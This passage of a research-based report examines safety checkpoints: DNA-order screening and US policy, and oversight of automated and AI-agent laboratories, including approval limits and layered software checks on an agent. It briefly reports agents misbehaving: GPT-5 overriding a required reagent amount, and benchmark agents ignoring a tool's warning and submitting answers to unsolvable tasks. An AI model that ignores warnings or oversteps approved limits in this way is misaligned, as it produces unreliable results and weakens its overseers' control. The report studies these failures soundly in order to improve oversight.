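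The two studies also covered different groups of patients. Pittsburgh's figures cover very sick children arriving from elsewhere, who often need drugs within minutes, while Stanford's cover all the hospital's patients. A system that slowed down emergencies but improved routine prescribing could raise the death rate in Pittsburgh's group and lower it in Stanford's.

But urgent drugs reached patients 20% faster with Stanford's system than before, Longhurst told Merrill in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates*. Stanford had the advantage of adopting its system later, and Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* describes how the hospital's staff prepared by studying what had happened at other children's hospitals with the same core software. Pittsburgh eventually found the causes of its increase and reversed it.

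Neither result is typical. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings* (2024) collected 54 findings on electronic records and deaths. Twenty-three showed a significant fall in deaths, 29 showed no clear effect, and two showed a significant rise. A result like Pittsburgh's is evidently rare, although studies that find a benefit may be easier to publish.

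Another hospital drew on Pittsburgh's experience when installing its system in a children's intensive care unit. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, it prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors had less to type, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. It also let staff get drugs in an emergency without using the ordering system, so only the few patients who couldn't wait went without the software's checks. Deaths didn't rise in the 13 months after installation.

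## Screening DNA orders before they are made

Many companies that make DNA check orders before filling them. Unlike a doctor who has ordered a drug for the wrong patient and is usually glad to have the mistake caught, the customers these companies are mainly looking for hope to go unnoticed.

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds to match a sequence typed into a computer. The sequence is written in four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. Genes are usually hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial microbes, and nearly all of this work is harmless. But a skilled person could use it to make a dangerous virus without having a sample of one.

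### How a supplier checks an order

A customer enters a sequence on a supplier's website. The supplier's software compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer, for example by searching sanctions lists and confirming that the customer's email address belongs to the institution they named. If the software flags the sequence, a member of staff decides whether the match is real and whether the customer has a good reason to order the DNA. They may read the customer's publications or ask for proof of a grant or a biosafety approval. The supplier then makes the DNA and posts it. Langenkamp's *Clarifying DNA Screening* gives a delivery time of six to nine business days.

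Mail order made this checkpoint possible because customers who couldn't make DNA themselves had to send a supplier the exact sequence they wanted. The supplier could then refuse the order before the DNA existed. Suppliers could therefore add a deliberate check to a process that nobody had set up for security. A three-hour review also hardly matters to a customer who already expects to wait a week for delivery.

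A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its manufacturer may check the buyer at the sale, but nobody outside the laboratory sees what the machine makes afterwards unless it is designed to report its jobs. The laboratory no longer needs a supplier to make the DNA or has to wait for delivery. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, reports that few of these machines are in use now but that they are on track to make longer sequences and become more common.

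A laboratory arguing for a benchtop machine would count the days saved on each order, like the firm arguing for instant paperwork in the first section. But biosecurity specialists noticed that the machine also bypassed screening by suppliers. They could see this because suppliers had already made screening, which began as an accident of the mail-order business, into a named procedure with published rules.

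### Why misuse is different from a mistake

More time helps people catch their own mistakes, but it doesn't make someone who intends harm more likely to cancel. A supplier that held every order for ten days but checked none would stop almost no misuse. The earlier formula for the catch rate is therefore of little use here, because catching misuse depends on whether anyone examines the order and how well. In this respect, the supplier acts like one of Surden's latent constraints on privacy.

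Screening can also catch honest mistakes. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the risk as "unintentional or deliberate misuse". A student might order a sequence without knowing that special rules apply to it, and the supplier's questions would reveal the problem before the order arrived.

A check for misuse can also deter people, which a check for slips cannot do. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. If screening deters people in the same way, a supplier that stops no dangerous orders may still be preventing some, and its count of stopped orders would be as hard to interpret as a hospital's count of cancelled orders.

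It is difficult to measure how well DNA screening works. Researchers could ask doctors about their cancelled medical orders, but they can't expect an honest answer from someone planning an attack. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there are no known attempts from which to estimate how often screening catches them.

The benefit of screening also depends on how many suppliers do it, whereas a hospital's second nurse protects its patients whatever other hospitals do. In a model that IFP describes, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% reduces the risk only slightly, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50% or 60%. The result depends on assumptions about people who have never been observed, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. But the general pattern is plausible, and it is the main argument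 for making screening compulsory.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of a dangerous virus's DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. This drew considerable attention to the lack of checks, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the US research consortium EBRC. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as the product of "a progression of reactive steps" by government and industry.

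The US government first tied federal funding to screening in April 2024, through the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024). According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR in the US health department, scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the framework. Companies declared their own compliance, and customers could not tell from these declarations whether a company's screening had gaps. Independent tests have found such gaps over the years, some of which have since been patched.

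In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies, through Executive Order 14292, to revise or replace the framework and add enforcement. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity. The policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA, and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.

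The table compares the policy with the 2024 framework. Its details of the earlier rules come partly from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's compliance guides for machine makers (2024) and DNA suppliers (2025).

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the supplier | The supplier itself | NIST verifies the screening system, and also tests suppliers |
| What the supplier screens | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
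| Benchtop machines | Makers check buyers, and build in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The records could help investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer long after delivery, though they can't stop an order. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the system with orders meant to trigger it.

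A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, which would add another checkpoint before an order reaches the supplier.

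The screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. It puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models that design DNA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The check can wait until someone orders the DNA because a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone. Drug regulators reason similarly when they let a firm make a new batch but not sell it.

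### A checkpoint inside the machine

The rule for benchtop machines restores a checkpoint that automation had removed. In the mail-order business, the supplier had to agree to make the DNA. A benchtop machine let customers make a sequence without anyone else's agreement. Under the new rule, the machine can't start a job until a screener that NIST has verified approves it.

Checking only the sale of a synthesizer would leave most of its use unchecked, because a laboratory buys the machine once and may run it thousands of times, perhaps with different operators. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it checked its customers' orders but not the ones its router generated from them. The new rule requires a check of each sequence after the last decision.

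The synthesizer must also reject a job when it gets no answer from the screener, whereas a drug manufacturer may go ahead if the FDA does not respond within the 30-day hold. The rule for synthesizers is safer, but a slow screener would delay laboratories, and an outage could stop a good deal of harmless work. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, and IFP thinks modern cryptography can make screening possible on machines with no network connection.

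The rule doesn't restore the postal delay, but most jobs don't need it, because a program can quickly clear an ordinary sequence and let the machine start. A flagged job may still need a person to review it, and the laboratory will notice that wait much more than it would have with mail order, because three hours adds little to a week but may be most of the wait for a job that would otherwise start at once. Screeners will therefore face more pressure to review flags quickly or to flag fewer jobs.

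The 2024 framework already included much of this. Its built-in screening was due on 13 October 2026, about three weeks before the new policy appeared, and the change delayed full enforcement by about a year. But the new version has a government body to test whether the screening works. This testing matters more for a machine than for a mail-order supplier, because the machine's owner may never deal with staff who could notice something odd.

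### The cost of a flagged order

Most of the cost of screening comes from the small share of orders that need human review. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts that share at about 5% and estimates that one flag can take several hours to review. A supplier that receives 1,000 orders a week and spends three hours on each flag would need 150 hours of review a week, or nearly four full-time staff. If one order a year were dangerous, those staff would clear about 2,600 harmless flags for that one. Hospital doctors override most drug warnings under similar conditions, so besides paying its reviewers, a supplier has to worry about whether they stay attentive.

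Checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while screening its sequence costs 53 pence, according to estimates cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). The customer check averages 95 pence across all gene-length orders, flagged or not, which fits a flag rate of just over 1%. At a rate of 5%, the average would be about £3.65, so it depends heavily on how often the software raises a false alarm.

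Better databases could reduce false alarms. Dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, and *Practical Questions* recommends removing these genes from the lists that screening software uses. Suppliers also need to know what the government expects of them. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all of them said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough". Scientists couldn't predict which orders a supplier would flag or what documents they would need to clear a flagged order. A common standard from NIST would help with both, even if suppliers still flagged as many orders.

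AI can take over some of the searching. Acelas and colleagues tested five AI models on 41 customer profiles, using tasks such as confirming where a customer worked and finding relevant publications. The best model, with a person reviewing its report, cost $1.18 and took 2.5 minutes per customer. Two experts working by hand averaged $14.04 and 15.6 minutes per customer. The model's decisions to raise a flag were right 90.2% of the time and the experts' 89.0%, a difference too small to matter in a test of this size.

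These costs leave out correspondence with the customer, which is partly why they are so much lower than the other estimates. The two experts were also co-authors, and one of the authors works for a company that sells screening services. A saving of about 90% on the search itself is still credible, because most of the work is looking things up. However, the reviewer spends only about 70 seconds on each AI report. That may be enough to approve a clear case, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of plausible reports could start approving them by habit, as the quality team did in Bhandari's example from drug manufacturing.

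### Firms that screen and firms that don't

A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money while other people bear the risk, whereas a bank that lets a mistaken order through loses its own money and so has a reason to pay for checks. Respondents in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* put the cost of screening at about $15 an order and said it had stayed flat while the price of DNA fell. IFP gives $70 to $210 as the typical price of a gene-length order, so screening would be 7% to 21% of that. *Safety by design* concludes that firms that screen voluntarily put themselves at an economic disadvantage.

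In interviews for *Screening State of Play*, three consortium members with their own databases didn't think screening was too expensive, and others accepted the cost as part of running the business. Seven organisations passed at least some of their screening or import and export costs on to customers. But these were mostly firms that had chosen to screen, so we can learn little from the interviews about how much the cost matters to firms that hadn't. Hovde and colleagues report an estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened.

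Requiring every supplier to screen would remove this disadvantage, but it might also favor large suppliers over small ones. Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because free screening software exists. That software reduces the cost of checking sequences, which was already low, but does much less to reduce the hours that staff spend on customers. *Practical Questions* warns that smaller companies may become less competitive if they have to pass these costs on. Having to keep records for eight years may also burden start-ups, which might not last that long.

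A British study, which Hovde and colleagues also cite, estimated that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits are much less certain because they depend on how likely a rare disaster is and how much screening would reduce that chance. The study does show that screening can be worthwhile even if a disaster is not very likely, because the possible damage is so large.

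### Gaps in the policy and the bills in Congress

NSTM-6 is enforced through federal funding, so it doesn't cover companies, laboratories and individuals who use only private money. The policy encourages suppliers to screen everyone's orders but can't require it. Some suppliers may find it simpler to treat all customers alike, but NTI points out that those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress.

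Machines already in laboratories are another gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on *Science*'s reporting, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries that the policy applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require this. As a partial remedy, older guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises manufacturers to sell the special chemicals their machines need only to legitimate customers, even if nobody checked those customers when they first bought the machine. Manufacturers would then have a regular chance to check who was using an old machine, though not what they were making.

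Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Because the system depends on NIST's standards and tests, a delay at NIST could leave suppliers with requirements they have no approved way to meet. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expects it to add greatly to the workload of universities' biosafety officers. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic that screening DNA orders could not prevent.

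Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States, whoever pays. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a court could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on a person or $750,000 on a company for a violation.

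S. 3741 also tries to limit the delays. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and wouldn't have to check customers who order clearly harmless products. This would leave reviewers more time for unusual cases. But the bill doesn't mention machines already in use. It also leaves the Commerce Department to decide how screening on a new machine should work, which NSTM-6 describes more specifically.

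A House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. People outside Congress, including suppliers, support this. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

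A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), would address part of NIST's funding problem by authorising $5 million a year for its screening work from 2027 to 2031. The House passed it in July, but the Senate must also pass it, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

### Screening outside the United States

When Acelas and colleagues published their study in July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA suppliers to check their customers. The Biotech Act that the European Commission had proposed in December 2025 was still a draft. It would require suppliers to assess whether a customer had a legitimate need for a "biotechnology product of concern". RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares this kind of requirement with voluntary guidance and with a rule tied to EU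 funding, much like the American one.

Britain has made compulsory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. China has about a third of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, more than any other country, and some of its suppliers belong to the voluntary consortium. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

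*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because suppliers want access to the American market. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This incentive works only on suppliers that want American business, and it would weaken if the United States changed its policy.

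## Laboratories run remotely and by AI agents

A DNA supplier reads a customer's order and mails back a tube of DNA, while a cloud laboratory runs the whole experiment. The customer sends instructions as computer code, robots in another building carry them out, and the customer receives the data. In a self-driving laboratory, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment, so the process is a closed loop if nobody has to approve each round.

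One of the largest of these laboratories belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. Michigan Public (2026) describes one-armed robots in glass cases, a track that carries equipment between them, and a screen showing each robot's tasks for the day. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* argues that scientists should be able to tell a laboratory what they want to measure, instead of which pipette tip to move where. That would save them a lot of tedious work, but they would also stop reading the detailed steps, where some mistakes are easiest to see.

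### What a technician could notice

Suppose a protocol calls for 50 millilitres of a reagent when its author meant 5.0. A technician working by hand might notice that the amount is unusual, find that the bottle holds only 20, see the mixture turn an odd colour, or ask a colleague whether the number looks right. Nobody designed most of these checks, and all of them are lost when a robot runs the same protocol from code, unless someone builds replacements.

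| What the technician did | What it might reveal | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the protocol | An impossible volume or a missing step | A program that tests the plan against fixed rules |
| Fetched the reagents | An empty bottle, or a strange list of ingredients | An inventory check |
| Watched the mixture | An odd colour, a spill, an empty tube | Cameras, and control samples with a known result |
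| Asked a colleague | A plan that is possible but pointless | Review by an expert or a second AI model |

Automated checks cover less than the human checks they replace. An inventory program can report that a bottle is empty, but a person restocking it might also ask why anyone would want three particular chemicals together.

Some delay remained with early laboratory robots because somebody had to translate the experiment into commands. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) calls this set-up "surprisingly slow" and presents AutoLabs, an AI system that does the translation. A person who has to spell out every movement will probably notice gaps in the protocol, such as a missing instruction for when to close the lid. If AutoLabs fills in such gaps by itself, the scientist may never learn about them.

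Technicians also miss many errors. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of biological experiments. Many liquids are clear, so someone who swaps two tubes may notice nothing wrong for the rest of the day.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes new solid materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with x-rays, and an AI agent interprets the scan and proposes the next experiments. The lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). People set the research direction, improve the machines and deal with breakdowns. If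 a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the work halts and an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed to look through the laboratory's cameras.

Stopping works well for a jammed rack because the machine can detect the jam, but the A-Lab's best-known problem set off no alarm. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and about two years later the journal published a correction. Determining what the robots had made was a matter of interpretation, so a camera pointed at the furnace would not have settled the dispute.

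At 100 times human speed, such an error is also more expensive, because many more experiments build on it before anyone notices.

### Six months of GPT-5 and robots

Ginkgo and OpenAI had the language model GPT-5 design mixtures for making protein without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds over six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. The cheapest mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method's $698.

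Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, so GPT-5 didn't control the robots directly. It filled in a form that listed the contents of each small well on a plate. A program then rejected any plate with the wrong layout, missing controls, unavailable reagents or forbidden volumes. The researchers asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail this check.

Two flawed plates passed, and people discovered them only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the total volume was too large. In the other, it converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well ended up containing only glucose and ribose. A technician asked to fetch only those two sugars for an experiment meant to make protein would probably have questioned the instruction.

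Two bad plates out of 480 is a low rate, and neither did any harm beyond the wasted materials. But both errors were large enough for someone to recognise afterwards. If GPT-5 had added 2 units of an ingredient instead of the intended 3, the plate would have passed the check and the result would have looked like an ordinary mediocre mixture.

Before the reactions started, an instrument measured the light from each well to confirm that the protein standards and the cell extract were there. This was the robots' rough equivalent of a person glancing at the plate, but it checked only for those two things, while a person may also notice something they weren't looking for.

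The reactions usually took 20 hours, but a full round averaged about a month. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that identical mixtures were giving very different results. Ginkgo's staff used the extra time to test the stock solutions by hand and make the robots dispense them more accurately, reducing the typical variation between identical mixtures from over 40% to 17%. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Had the loop started a new round every day, it would have produced many more plates of unreliable data before anyone fixed the problem.

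The results jumped in the fourth round, just after people had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, the paper describing the best existing method, better DNA and better cell extract. These changes make it hard to say how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5.

Smith and colleagues also tried using a second language model in place of the colleague at the next bench. In the first three rounds, this model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored the designs. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and the cost kept falling in the two later rounds without scoring. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little reason to count the AI reviewer as a safeguard.

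### AutoDNA

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. The user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and write the robots' instructions. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes six agents with separate jobs, such as searching the literature, tracking reagent stocks, writing code and running it.

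In one test, the agent that wrote the code left out the transfer of a reagent, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. It found and corrected the error by comparing its code with the descriptions of the instruments. A technician would have noticed the empty tube too, so in this case the automatic check did replace the person. In another test, AutoDNA ran two versions of an experiment in parallel and finished in under seven hours, compared with 24 hours if they had run in sequence. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that the published paper gives a speed-up of 3.2 times, slightly less than in the earlier version.

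Accounts differ on how much people still did. EconoTimes reports that they only maintained the equipment, for example by restocking it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Interpreting a result gives a person a chance to notice that it makes no sense.

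The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubts that AutoDNA has enough human oversight. He told *Nature* that once the operation is set up, "you can't keep track of it." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's designers, replied that the laboratory would need a biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps where a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Chen was describing what such a laboratory ought to have, and so conceded most of Lucks's point.

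Neither of them specified what a person should approve, but approving every hardware operation would be impractical. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that AutoDNA carried out 11,382 such operations in its longest demonstration, which stored digital data in DNA and read it back. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take a person about 32 hours, and the record of hospital drug warnings suggests that the person would stop reading long before the end. The approval therefore has to cover something larger than a single operation, such as a plan or a set of limits.

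### An agent that works inside approved limits

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built a system on this principle at the University of Toronto. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, controls what an instrument does next. The instrument separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass and light absorption. The test compared six ways of making an organic dye. People mixed the chemicals by hand in 28 wells, and the agent had to find the well with the most dye.

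Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve a card that set out the objective, the measure of success, the method, the amount to inject, the wells the agent could use and the maximum number of measurements. The researcher also had to switch on a separate control that let the agent act. The agent then needed no further approval to choose a well, have it measured, interpret the result, repeat a failed measurement or decide when to stop. It couldn't approve its own limits, use a well outside the list, delete records or edit the log of its own actions.

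The agent never sends a command straight to the instrument. It sends a request, and software tests the request in several places:

1. On the laboratory's server, a program checks that the emergency stop is off, the researcher has allowed the agent to act, and the request fits the approved limits and method.
2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project, and opens a record for the measurement.
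3. A program on the instrument's own computer checks that the method is on its approved list, that nobody else is using the instrument and that the queue has room.
4. Once the job is in the queue, the system checks its status at once to see whether it failed to start.

If a request fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can correct the request. The third check is valuable because it runs on a different computer from the agent. A fault in the agent's software might disable the first check, but the instrument's computer would still reject a method that isn't on its list.

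In the real experiment the agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the checks blocked or deferred 12 of them.

| Why the software stopped the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The same experiment already had an approved campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher hadn't yet allowed the agent to act | 1 |
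| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

The software refused 12 of 465 calls, but that proportion understates how often it blocked the agent's actions, because many of the calls only read or analysed data. The agent tried to have a well measured 41 times, and the software refused 10 of those attempts, roughly a quarter. All 12 refusals happened in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

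These were mostly traffic problems. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the experiment didn't test how well the checks would stop a determined or badly confused agent. Nobody tested the emergency stop either. It is designed to block new requests but not to interrupt a measurement once the instrument has started. That is fine for a measurement of a few minutes but would be much less acceptable for an overheating reaction.

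The only breach of the limits came from the researcher, who decided about 20 minutes after approving the experiment to measure every well and wanted to raise the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface couldn't amend an approved plan, so the new maximum was entered directly into the database, bypassing the approval step. The change was sensible and did no harm, but chemical plant operators have learned to distrust reasonable changes that skip review. If an approval system has no quick way to handle such changes, people will learn to go around it.

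The agent ended up measuring every well, so the real experiment couldn't show how good its choices were. Liu and colleagues replayed the saved data 23 times with different limits on the number of measurements. With eight or more allowed, the agent found the best well every time, typically on about its seventh measurement. Picking wells at random would take 14.5 measurements on average. In the single replay that allowed all 28, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st measurement. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that limiting an agent's measurements also changes how it searches, which the person who sets the limit may not expect.

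Liu and colleagues checked the agent's interpretation more thoroughly than its behaviour. Three chemists reviewed its identification of the dye, and the team made a pure sample by another route and confirmed that it gave the same signal. The A-Lab's critics had also raised doubts about interpretation. Such checks take far longer than approving a card, but a laboratory needs to do them only for the few results it intends to rely on.

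### How a small error grows in a loop

A wrong result from a single experiment misleads whoever reads it, but in a loop it also determines what happens next. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake on this routine question and based later steps on the wrong answer.

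This is worse than an ordinary slip because the agent builds on the error. If it wrongly concludes that a molecule is safe for the liver, it keeps the molecule on its list, searches for similar ones, and ranks them by how closely they resemble the first. By the fifth step, it has a page of consistent findings that all depend on the first answer. Someone who reviews only the final ranking will find that every step follows from the one before.

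*Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent system for drug discovery, argues that errors multiply from stage to stage, and proposes quality checks that a result must pass before the next stage begins. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 5% chance of a serious error. About 23% of projects will contain at least one. If a check after every stage catches 80% of errors and people then redo the stage properly, about 5% of projects will finish with an error. A single check at the end that caught 80% of the flawed projects would do just as well by this measure, leaving about 4.5%. But checking between stages catches errors before anyone has paid for the later stages or done something irreversible.

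A final check also probably could not catch 80%, because an error can become harder to see as the work goes on. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that compared two weather forecasting systems. The agent corrected one half of a formula but left a one-character mistake in the other. This inflated the requested figure, but the ratios and percentages were still right, so the overall results looked plausible and the agent found nothing wrong when it reviewed its work.

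Sometimes the fault is too small for anyone to call it a mistake. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) examined what happens when the arithmetic inside a drug-research tool is slightly off. Decisions changed for eight of the twelve compounds in its confirmation set. One compound went forward without testing, yet the number assigned to testing stayed at 1,407, so a manager watching only that total would have missed the change. Compounds near a cut-off are the most exposed to such faults, and the share of decisions that change across all compounds is probably much lower than eight in twelve.

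An agent can also receive a correct warning and ignore it. In *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry tasks for AI agents, one model ranked a molecule first even after a tool flagged its formula as wrong. On tasks with no possible solution, agents submitted an answer in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that nothing could meet the requirements. A check that only advises the agent is therefore much weaker than one that blocks the next step, as the checks in Toronto do.

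Loops correct some errors without human help. A bad recipe generally gives a bad result, as when the plate of sugars made no protein, and the next round tries something else. This works because the measurement is independent of the plan. If the measurement or its interpretation is wrong, the loop cannot correct the error, and later rounds will move towards whatever recipes the error makes look good. A laboratory with time for only one kind of human check would do better to check the measurements than the recipes.

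### The case for robots

People who build these laboratories can fairly reply that human technicians are a poor standard of safety. A technician may skip a step, forget to note the omission, and later honestly report having done it. A robot logs the time and volume of each transfer and repeats a procedure with little variation.

At Ginkgo, for example, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20 when the laboratory was busy. The system recorded the actual times, and GPT-5 received them with the results in later rounds. In a laboratory that worked by hand, staff might well have written "20 hours" for every plate.

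In Toronto, the agent caught mistakes that people had probably made. Every well was supposed to contain the same amount of a known substance, but two showed no trace of it. The agent flagged these as failed transfers, which people had done by hand. The team also reprocessed the saved data in different software, which few handwritten notebooks would allow, and got the same overall ranking.

This is a good argument about finding the cause of an error but a weaker one about noticing the error, because a log, like Knight Capital's unread emails, helps only when someone has a reason to open it. Exact repetition can also hide errors. If a robot always dispenses 5% too little, all its copies of an experiment will agree and all will be wrong, whereas two careless technicians would at least get different results. Laboratories can catch such errors by including samples with a known answer, as the Toronto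 team did, and by repeating important results on different equipment.

### What scientists want to keep

Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and tools for science, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. The scientists were happy to hand over large datasets, code, documentation and repetitive paperwork, but wanted to keep the ability to verify the work and to decide who is responsible for it.

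They wanted to check not only an agent's final answer but also which sources it had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Ai2 adds that a researcher who automates part of a laboratory protocol must be confident that the agent will respect physical limits such as temperature and toxicity. It concludes that scientists should help choose which tasks agents take on.

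Some interviewees worried about their own skills. One early-career biologist limited the use of AI while learning techniques to teach to future students, and another researcher questioned the value of getting a correct result without learning anything from it. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators, and a scientist who has never run an experiment by hand would likewise be a poor choice to approve an agent's plan.

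Seventeen people from Ai2's existing network can't represent scientists in general, and they described what they wanted, which may differ from what they would do on a busy day. Their answers are also in tension with the reason for building these laboratories. If an agent runs 13 measurements overnight, the scientist saves an evening of work but would need much of the next morning to read everything the agent did.

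### Safe operation and biosecurity

All the checks described so far test whether an experiment will run properly, not whether anyone should run it. James Zou made this distinction in a commentary on AutoDNA that Turner quotes: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation first, which may reveal that a robot is about to measure an empty tube, but a harmful experiment with no mistakes in it would pass.

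Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their system, whose checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether the chemistry is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate program to assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits. The lack of such a program mattered little in Toronto, because people had mixed the chemicals and the agent could only measure them.

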